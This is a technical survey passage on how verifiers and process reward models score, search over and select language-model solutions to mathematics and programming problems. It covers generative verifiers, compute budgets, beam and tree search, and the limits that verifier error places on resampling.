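A general-purpose model can write an analysis without special training, but it often fails to reach a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted several open reasoning models to check solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. A 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict in 13–19% of cases, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave none in more than half. Sometimes the model repeated itself, and sometimes it solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the results by 3 to 4 points.

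Fixing this took little data. The team had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept 1,000 analyses in which every step verdict matched the human label. These contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. Training on them produced ThinkPRM. The 14-billion-parameter version failed to reach a verdict in only 2.3% of cases, and its F1 score rose from 72.8 to 87.3 on one part of the test and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the other. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a verifier does well on both sound and flawed solutions.) Some of that gain comes from reaching a verdict more often.

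Khalifa and colleagues also trained a scorer from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 F1 points. ThinkPRM was also better at choosing among candidates in two fields that neither verifier had trained on, leading by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming. That is about seven of the 86 physics questions and nine of the 200 programming problems. ThinkPRM needed so few labels because the base model could already reason at length, an ability that a scorer doesn't use.

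In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier writes an analysis of each step and a short program that tests it. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text before the verifier gives a verdict.

The training set had 23,000 examples, all based on MATH problems. To label a step, the team sampled continuations from before and after it, then divided the success rate after the step by the rate before it. A step passed if this ratio was at least 0.8. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25 has a ratio of 0.33 and fails, whereas a hard label would pass it. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and code and located the first error, and the team discarded the roughly 51% of the data where its verdicts and the sampled labels disagreed. Although the set was small, building it took a lot of computation, with up to 2,048 solutions per problem and 32 to 128 continuations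 per step.

Zhao and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter verifier with parts of the method removed. The table gives its average F1 on ProcessBench, combining eight runs wherever the verifier wrote anything before its verdict.

| What the verifier wrote before its verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

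Running code helps, but the written analysis accounts for most of the gain. With a single run, the full version scored 75.2, compared with 73.5 for a scorer of the same size trained on about 344,000 examples and 78.3 for a scorer with 72 billion parameters.

Two OpenAI models from 2024 were prompted to act as judges. GPT-4o scored 61.9, well below the 7-billion-parameter verifier, but the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, higher than any of the trained verifiers in the comparison. Special training can make a small model into a good verifier, but a strong enough reasoning model may judge well without it.

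### What checking costs

Khalifa and colleagues point out that after a verifier writes an analysis, the probability it gives to "yes" is usually close to 0 or 1. A single analysis may therefore leave many candidates almost tied. Averaging the probabilities from several analyses separates the candidates, but each analysis can take as much compute as generating another solution, or more.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether the same computation would do more good if it went into extra solutions and a majority vote. They count the cost of writing one solution as one unit. If an analysis is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V analyses each cost

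C = S(1 + λV)

Their trained verifier could write up to twice as much as the generator, so they set λ = 2. A budget of 520 units then buys any of the following:

| Solutions | Analyses per solution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0 | 520 × 1 |
| 104 | 2 | 104 × 5 |
| 40 | 6 | 40 × 13 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 × 65 |

When a verifier writes 32 analyses of each solution, checking takes more than 98% of the computation. Comparing methods only by the number of solutions leaves this out. By that measure, a verifier built from Llama-3.1-8B matched majority vote on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the computation used for checking, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

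Checking eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving, in this case at about 128 solutions. Checking also helps most on hard problems, where the right answer is less likely to be the most common one. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the verifier nearly doubled voting's best result, using 256 times the computation. The break-even point also depends on the verifier's quality. A trained verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model with only a prompt, and when the reasoning model QwQ-32B checked its own solutions to the 2025 AIME, it matched voting with 4 times the computation.

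The comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of verifiers, because Singhi and colleagues used best-of-N instead of a weighted vote. It also leaves out tasks such as programming, where a plain majority vote can't be used.

Where checking is worthwhile, the budget still has to cover both solutions and analyses. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the team fitted the best split at each budget with two power laws:

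S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With 16 times the computation, the best number of solutions grows by a factor of 4.9 and the best number of analyses per solution by a factor of 2.9. If 16 solutions with 8 analyses each are the best use of 272 units of computation, then the best use of 4,352 units under the fit is about 78 solutions with 24 analyses each. This uses only 3,822 units because the team fitted the two exponents separately.

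The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.69 and 0.43 for a Llama model with 70 billion. In all three cases the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks, but the exact split differs between models.

### Combining many weak verifiers

Repeated analyses from one model tend to make the same mistakes. A system can instead combine the verdicts of different verifiers, such as several scorers and prompted judges. A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weighting verifiers by accuracy avoids this, but normally requires labelled answers to measure that accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, which estimates each verifier's accuracy largely from how the verifiers agree and disagree.

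It can be possible to estimate verifiers' accuracies from how often they agree, without knowing which solutions are correct. As a simplified case, suppose that verifiers A, B and C are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, make mistakes independently, and are each equally accurate on right and wrong solutions. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A and C agree 56% of the time, and B and C 54%. Someone could calculate the three accuracies from these agreement rates alone, provided that each verifier does better than chance.

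The best weight for a verifier with accuracy p is then log(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.39 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C, so A outvotes B and C together. But if verifiers make the same mistakes, they agree often without being accurate, and the accuracy estimates come out too high.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level MMLU questions, the fitted accuracy curve levels off at about 84% for Weaver and 72% for majority vote, while coverage approaches 99%. Weaver's advantage over simpler combinations is less clear. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, the fitted curves give Weaver 61% and a naive ensemble 58% with 10 samples, but the gap is less than a point with 100 samples.

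### Fourteen subjects

Most of the evidence for generative verifiers comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them in more domains. They built four verifiers from the same base models: an outcome scorer, a step scorer, a generative verifier that judges whole solutions and one that judges each step.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question and covers 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions. Llama-3.1-70B was given the correct answers and labelled the solutions' steps. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses for training the generative verifiers, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. At test time, the verifiers chose among solutions that five models had written to 2,063 new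 questions. Each generative score was an average over 10 analyses.

The team first reproduced the familiar results in mathematics, using human step labels. The step scorer beat the outcome scorer, and both generative verifiers beat both scorers. Across the 14 subjects, however, the step scorer only matched the outcome scorer. The generative step verifier did worse than the other three, and the generative outcome verifier did best overall. The same pattern held with two other base models.

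Writing out an analysis therefore helped outside mathematics, but mainly when the verifier judged the whole solution. On separate medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers did better than both scorers. Training each verifier on a single subject instead of all 14, and so on less data, made the scorers much worse but the generative verifiers only slightly worse.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of step verification partly to the length of solutions. To accept a good solution, a step verifier has to pass every step, so each extra step is another chance to reject it wrongly. They also prove that the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps for step verifiers, but stays bounded for outcome verifiers. This difference follows partly from their assumption that the random part of an outcome verifier's error does not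 grow with length.

The data support this explanation only in part. For each verifier, the researchers compared the average solution length in a subject with the gain over majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative step verifier, −0.06 for the step scorer, 0.32 for the outcome scorer and 0.40 for the generative outcome verifier. Only the correlation for the generative step verifier is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude above about 0.53 with 14 subjects.

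Step verifiers also reject solutions in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, because they learn to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and both step verifiers did particularly badly on them. Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as recoveries, but some may have reached the right answer by luck, and a step verifier is right to reject those.

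Labels based on sampling are also less reliable when the model completing a partial solution recovers from wrong steps. *Athena* (2025), which trains step verifiers for problems with images, reports a preliminary experiment in which a reasoning model completed the partial solutions. The model recovered so often that the method labelled more than 98% of all steps as correct.

When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted the human labels in PRM800K, the step scorer got much worse, which suggests that the automatic labels in the other subjects would also hurt it. The corruption affected the generative step verifier less, but that verifier was trained mostly on short solutions and then tested on longer ones. This happened because the team kept an analysis for training only if its verdicts matched the labels for every step up to the first error. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, 77% of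 five-step solutions pass this filter but only 21% of 30-step ones. The verifier gained least over majority vote in the subjects where the mismatch in length was largest. The team tried better labels and a looser filter, but neither reduced the mismatch much or improved the results, so it is unclear how much of the failure the filter explains.

The generative outcome verifier, the best of the four, took 0.0571 seconds per solution on MMLU-Pro, over a hundred times as long as the scorers, which took 0.0005. Lee and colleagues recommend it for mixed subjects and long solutions, and recommend a step scorer when solutions are short, labels are clean and time is limited.

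Step labels can still help a generative verifier. Khalifa and colleagues trained one verifier on 65,000 analyses filtered by human step labels and another on 128,000 filtered only by whether the final verdict was right. The first verifier was clearly better, despite the smaller training set. The researchers tested both in a search that repeatedly scored unfinished solutions, whereas Lee and colleagues had their verifiers choose among finished ones.

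## How can a verifier steer a solution while it is being written?

Many attempts at a problem fail early, and a verifier that scores partial solutions lets a system abandon them before they are finished. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 4% of a set of hard games when it wrote three intermediate equations in one go, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation.

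### Searching a tree of partial solutions

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured those failures and then treated the game as a search through a tree. The root is the problem, and each branch adds a step. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

At each level, GPT-4 proposed several next equations for every partial solution. The same model, with a different prompt, then acted as the verifier and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system kept the five best partial solutions and moved to the next level. This solved 74% of 100 games, compared with 45% when the system kept only one partial solution per level. When GPT-4 instead made 100 independent attempts per game, at least one was correct in 49% of the games. Search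 can therefore beat even a perfect choice among independent attempts, because it changes which solutions the generator writes.

The game suits this method unusually well because it takes three steps and a model can often recognize immediately that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version, which follows the most promising branch until it finishes or its score falls below a threshold, then goes back to try another. A later method in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), which can stop as soon as it reaches the target, solved 81% of the games of 24 with fewer tokens.

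### Beam search, lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

Keeping a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each level is called beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, applied it to the MATH competition problems with a trained step verifier. With a budget of 16 candidates, one setting of their method works like this:

1. The generator writes 16 possible first steps.
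2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best 4.
3. The generator writes 4 different continuations of each, one step long, which brings the number back to 16.
4. The system repeats the scoring and continuing until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds, and then takes a weighted vote.

A step's consequences may only become clear later. In lookahead search, the generator therefore writes up to k further steps before the verifier scores the result, and the system uses that score to judge the original step. Each candidate then requires k + 1 times as much generation. With k = 3, a generation budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates.

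Monte Carlo tree search can also return to branches that it neglected earlier. It repeats a cycle: walk down the tree from the problem to a partial solution, add a new step, estimate how good the result is, and use the estimate to update the average score of every step on the path. On the way down, a common rule picks the step with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the parent, n counts visits to the step, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose one step has averaged 0.6 over 20 visits and another 0.5 over 4. With c = 0.5, their values are 0.80 and 0.95, so the search tries the second one next. Snell and colleagues describe their lookahead search as a special case without the random exploration, which they considered less useful once the verifier is already trained.

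### When search beats independent samples

Snell and colleagues compared these methods using Google's PaLM 2-S*. A verifier trained on OpenAI's human step labels was easy to exploit, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, so they trained one on labels sampled from their own model instead.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N (here with a weighted vote) at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same computation. The researchers then sorted the problems into five groups, according to how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts:

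- **The two easiest groups:** beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not.
- **The next two groups:** beam search consistently did better than best-of-N.
- **The hardest group:** no method made much progress.

The proposed explanation is that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so searching harder for high scores only turns up solutions that it overrates. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. On harder problems, right answers are rare among independent samples, so guidance can help more.

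Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64. Measuring difficulty by the verifier's average score instead of the true success rate worked almost as well. But both measures used 2,048 samples per problem, and the comparison left out that computation.

Later results for tree search in mathematics have been discouraging. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several tree searches guided by a step verifier, and none beat best-of-N, despite using more compute. The verifier's estimates of the chance of success were poor and became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper. Methods that relied heavily on intermediate scores did significantly worse than best-of-N. The tree search with the best average rank was a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used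 only the scores of finished solutions. DeepSeek's team also reported difficulties with tree search while developing its reasoning model R1.

### What an ideal rule would choose

These searches keep the steps with the highest scores. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, by Fadeeva and colleagues, starts instead from the distribution of solutions that a system would ideally draw from:

P\*(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · V(y | x)^α

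Here P is the probability that the generator writes solution y to problem x, V is the verifier's estimate of the probability that y is correct, and α sets the verifier's weight. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain generator. At α = 1, if the verifier's probabilities are accurate, P · V is the probability that the generator writes y and y is correct. Dividing by the sum of P · V over all solutions gives the distribution of the generator's solutions given that they are correct.

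To get the probability of a single next step, one adds up this expression over every way the solution could continue. Both P and V are products of one factor per step. The factors for the steps already on the page are the same for every candidate, so they cancel. What remains is

P\*(next step) ∝ P(step) · V(step)^α · Q(step)

where Q is the average of V^α for the rest of the solution, over the continuations that the generator would write. At α = 1, Q is the expected success of those continuations. In the following invented example, three steps are possible and α = 1.

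| Step | P: generator probability | V: step correctness | Q: future success | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.108 | 39% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 52% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 9% |

Step A is twice as likely as step B under the generator and also more likely to be correct, but it seldom leads to a solution. For instance, it might restate the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues give a real example, a problem that defines a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus one and asks how many related numbers can be prime. Beam search with step scores kept computing terms, up to the twenty-first. These steps were correct and the verifier scored them at or near 1.000, but they did not advance the proof.

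A search that always took the highest product would never choose A, but this rule still gives it a 39% chance, which matters when the scores are wrong.

### Accepting or redrawing a step

Calculating Q exactly would mean sampling many continuations of every candidate step, so Fadeeva and colleagues train a second model to predict it. The training target is the share of 10 sampled continuations that reach the right answer. They then weight each step by w = (V · Q)^α. This is another approximation when α is not 1, because the power of an average differs from the average of powers.

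The generator writes a step, and the system accepts it with probability w. If the system rejects the step, the generator writes another. The chance that a given step is written and accepted is P · w, so if the weights are right, accepted steps have exactly the intended distribution. In the example above, the weights are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.25, and the system accepts 27.7% of steps on average.

After five rejections, the system chooses one of the rejected steps with probability proportional to w / (1 − w). Dividing by 1 − w corrects for low-weight steps being over-represented among the rejected ones. In the example, the probability of five rejections is (1 − 0.277)^5, or 20%. The whole process produces five independent solutions, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

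The main experiment used a Qwen generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a step verifier with 7 billion. It covered two mathematics benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic puzzles. The table shows average accuracy and estimated computation per problem, in trillions of operations.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 45 |
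| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 58.7% | 211 |
| Beam search on predicted success, then a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Accept or redraw, α = 1 | 59.5% | 195 |
| Accept or redraw, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

The best setting beat the strongest beam search by 2.4 points, but used about a third more computation, and more than six times as much as the plain vote. On 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, the team's method was among the best at nearly all computation budgets. Its lead also depends on details of the baselines. A weighted vote that rates each solution by its lowest step score, instead of the product of its step scores, reached 61.1%.

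Multiplying V by Q accounts for little of the gain. At α = 10, the method scored 61.8% with V alone, 62.4% with Q alone and 63.1% with both. Beam search's score rose from 46.0% to 53.6% when it used both signals, and to 60.8% with a final vote as well. Much of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from drawing steps at random and voting over independent solutions.

The system also used the fallback often, for 46% of steps at α = 1 and 67% at α = 10. The rate was only 11–26% on MATH across all settings, but it reached 81% at α = 10 on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set. The guarantee of an exact distribution does not apply to fallback steps. In the three-step example, raising α to 10 makes B's weight about 680 times C's and over 18,000 times A's, so the fallback almost always takes B if it is among the five. At its best setting, the method is therefore close to taking the highest-scoring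 of five samples on most steps, although the separate solutions still keep some variety.

Guided generation also fails when the verifier scores reasoning by the wrong criterion. In one example, the question was whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to reasoning about whether the words were related in meaning, and guided generation answered no, while a plain majority vote answered correctly.

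### Why a wider beam can do worse

Suppose a verifier scores a wrong step 0.95 and a right one 0.90, and the generator is equally likely to write either. A beam with room for only one always keeps the wrong step. Under the ideal rule, with Q equal for both, the right step is kept 49% of the time at α = 1 and 37% at α = 10. Once the beam has discarded the right step, every solution contains the same mistake, so a final vote cannot remove it. Beam search also makes the solutions very similar. On a measure of differences in wording, it scored about 0.14 on 100 MATH problems, compared with 0.28 for the accept-or-redraw method and 0.49 for independent samples.

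A wider search gives the verifier more opportunities to overrate something. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model each score as true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate out of n is right, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by roughly

σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

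because the search picks the luckiest of n − 1 noisy scores. The inflation exceeds the right candidate's advantage once n passes 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²). This limit is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if it is three times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much larger search. In the team's beam search, a width of k produces k² candidates per step, so those limits correspond to widths of 1, 2 and 9.

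In this model, the right candidate gets harder to find as the pool grows, but taking the highest score still beats a random draw, which is right with probability 1/n, whenever Δ is positive. Search is worse than not searching only if the scorer's errors systematically favour wrong steps, as when it rewards fluent but mistaken text.

The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the generator's perplexity, which measures its average confidence in its text, and the other was a trained step verifier. A width of 1 means no search.

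| Generator | Own confidence, width 1 | Own confidence, width 4 | Step verifier, width 1 | Step verifier, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Wider beams did worse only when paths were scored by the generator's own confidence, and chance may explain part of those declines, since the standard errors at width 4 are about 3 points. With the trained verifier, all three generators did best at width 4, the widest that Dalal and colleagues had the resources to test. In one biology question, a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009 points when scored by confidence. In that subject, 44% of selections had margins below 0.1. The team suggests checking such margins in a small trial before running a wide search.

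Fadeeva and colleagues found that accuracy also declined with a trained verifier on problems unlike its training data. When beam search used the verifier's step scores, accuracy began to fall at a beam width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on science questions. On MATH, which was close to the training data, beam search remained competitive.

### How small errors build up over a long solution

Random selection avoids some of these problems, but small errors can still accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a generator that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random. A string is acceptable if it contains no *c*, so an ideal system would write *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the verifier rejects every *c* but overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%. A system that samples each letter in proportion to generator probability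 times verifier score will choose *a* 52.4% of the time.

That hardly matters for 10 letters, but in 1,000 letters the system writes about 524 a's on average instead of 500, a larger shift than the 16 or so that chance alone usually causes. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, grows from roughly 0.06 at 10 letters to 0.19 at 100 and 0.55 at 1,000. Every string is still acceptable, so the error distorts the mix of answers without making any of them incorrect.

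Checking only complete strings would avoid the bias but take far too long, because only about one in 640 million random 50-letter strings contains no c.

In a second example, the verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late. Every candidate next step gets the same score, so the scores don't help the system choose between them. They can still show that the previous step was bad, but this is useful only if the system can go back.

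### Backtracking with a guarantee

The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. From any point, the walk can add a step or remove the last one:

- The weight of adding a step is the generator's probability for it times the verifier's score for the longer solution.
- The weight of going back is the verifier's score for the current partial solution.

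The walk moves with probabilities proportional to these weights, except that half the time it stays where it is, which makes its long-run behaviour well defined. Suppose the verifier scored the current partial solution 0.60, and the generator has two equally likely next steps that would score 0.10 and 0.20. Their weights are 0.05 and 0.10, and the weight for going back is 0.60, so when the walk moves, it goes back 80% of the time. If the current score were 0.15, the average of the next steps' scores, the walk would go back half the time when it moves. The walk therefore tends to back out of a partial solution that the verifier overrated once its continuations score badly.

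The main guarantee assumes that the check on complete solutions is exact and that each partial solution's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. In these examples, the true value is the chance that the generator will complete the partial solution acceptably. Under these assumptions, the complete solutions that the walk returns come as close as desired to the ideal distribution, and the remaining error does not grow with length.

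This works because each connection in the tree has the same weight in both directions, once the weight includes the generator's probability of reaching that connection. In such a walk, the long-run share of visits to a point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete solution has only one connection, whose weight is the generator's probability for the solution times the exact final score. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not the relative frequencies of complete solutions.

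For solutions of H steps, one run needs on the order of H² moves, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. A run may end on a partial solution, so the system may need on the order of H runs, or H³ moves in total. A known modification reduces the total to H², which is still a lot of computation for long solutions but far less than the exponential amount needed to filter complete ones.

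Learned verifiers rarely keep every error below a fixed limit. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs only a limit on the average error, without an exact final check. The walk then produces most solutions from the ideal distribution with a probability not too far below the ideal one. Best-of-N can choose among the walk's outputs, but the number of moves the walk makes in the proof grows as H^5.

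The experiments are small and do not include mathematical reasoning. In the letter task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than one-way sampling did, with a larger advantage for longer strings. VGB also produced more coherent sentences when a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to write without the letter "e". These benefits mostly required more computation. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first complete solution, but the theory does not cover stopping early.

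### Saving verifier calls

Search methods call the verifier many times per solution, and those calls often use most of the compute. *CORE* (2026) explains that a call may run a tool, a second model or a solver. It proposes using each rejection to rule out other partial solutions too. When an exact verifier finds a conflict, it identifies a set of decisions that cannot all appear in one solution, so the search can skip every other partial solution that contains that set.

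Another way to save compute is to run a lightweight check first. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses symbolic rules to discard invalid steps before a neural verifier scores them. If a share ρ of k candidates fails, the neural verifier scores only (1 − ρ)k. With 20 candidates and a 30% failure rate, that is 14 calls instead of 20. *interwhen* (2026) reduces waiting time. The generator keeps writing while the checks run, and waits for their results only before an action that would change something outside the model, such as writing data.

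*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that filters steps and decides where to check them. Simple rules first remove steps that are malformed or contradict known constraints. A small trained scorer then ranks the rest, and the verifier checks only the top few. The number it checks varies from one point in the solution to the next.

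On 500 MATH problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this method solved 55.2% with an average of 44.8 verifier calls, while beam search solved 51.8% with 64. That is 30% fewer calls, although the paper's abstract gives 44%. The next table shows the results as each part of the method is added.

| Method | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Filter first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
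| Filter, then rank | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Filter, rank and vary the number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Varying the number of checks contributed the most, but it is unclear why the rule works. Qu aims to check more steps where the choice is uncertain, and the formula adds checks when the ranking scores are widely spread. But a wide spread can also mean that one step is clearly better than the rest, while several nearly tied steps, which are harder to choose between, would get fewer checks.

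Counting verifier calls also leaves out the computation used for ranking, since the language model must process every candidate that passes the filter. On the hardest fifth of the problems, the small generator often produced no correct next step, so allocating the checks better could not help.

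## How far does more sampling help when the verifier makes mistakes?

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, so the benefit of drawing more samples can run out long before coverage stops growing.

### How coverage grows

In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite and checked the attempts with the projects' own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Some weak models gained far more in relative terms. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. No model in the Pythia family solved any of the same problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

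Coverage c after k samples often followed the curve

log c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results predicts 27% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. Those five attempts cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

Coverage grows more slowly than average accuracy would suggest, because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, 10 samples would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

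The accuracy of the submitted answer stops growing much earlier. For the same model on MATH, voting and a trained scorer levelled off at around 100 samples. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with accepted final answers and found sound reasoning in 96, so lucky guesses do not explain the plateau, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect. Early plateaus are common. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median best-of-N curve came within about 3 points of its highest accuracy by N = 10.

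### The precision ceiling

Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the exact chance of success on a problem from three rates:

- **p**, the chance that a candidate is correct
- **t**, the true acceptance rate, or the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate
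- **f**, the false acceptance rate, or the chance that it accepts a wrong one

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). After N draws,

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. More samples do not change this share, so the chance of success cannot exceed it.

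With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.27, s is 0.34 and the ceiling is 79%. The table compares this verifier with a stricter one that accepts only 2% of wrong answers.

| Samples | Coverage | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 77% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 92% |
| 50 | 100% | 79% | 95% |

At f = 0.1, drawing more than 10 samples adds about one point. Reducing f to 0.02 raises the ceiling to 95%, whereas keeping f at 0.1 and accepting every correct answer would raise it only to 81%. The system can draw another sample after the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, but it may submit a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

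The ceiling is much lower on hard problems, where large sample budgets add most of their coverage. If p is 0.01, the verifier with f = 0.1 accepts 11 wrong answers for every correct one, so success cannot exceed 8%.

The formula applies to a single problem and assumes that the candidates are independent. Applying it to a whole benchmark requires averaging over the problems. False acceptances matter less with few samples, because they reduce the chance of success by at most N × f. With f = 0.001 and 10 samples, the loss is at most one percentage point.

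### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ then showed which accepted programs were correct. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted each number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

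Programs that passed the tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models, which limits how much resampling can help those models. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of samples. Some of the models tested could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The limit also depends on the tests, and a subset of exercises with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

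A program with a hidden bug can also be worse than no program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a faulty one that passed the verifier, and gave 0 if nothing passed. They subtracted nothing for extra attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

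A program that passes on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, because repeated failure suggests that the exercise is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of exercises as easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the system stops at the first program that passes. These values give the following chances of stopping at each attempt.

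| Attempt | Stops with a correct program | Stops with a faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

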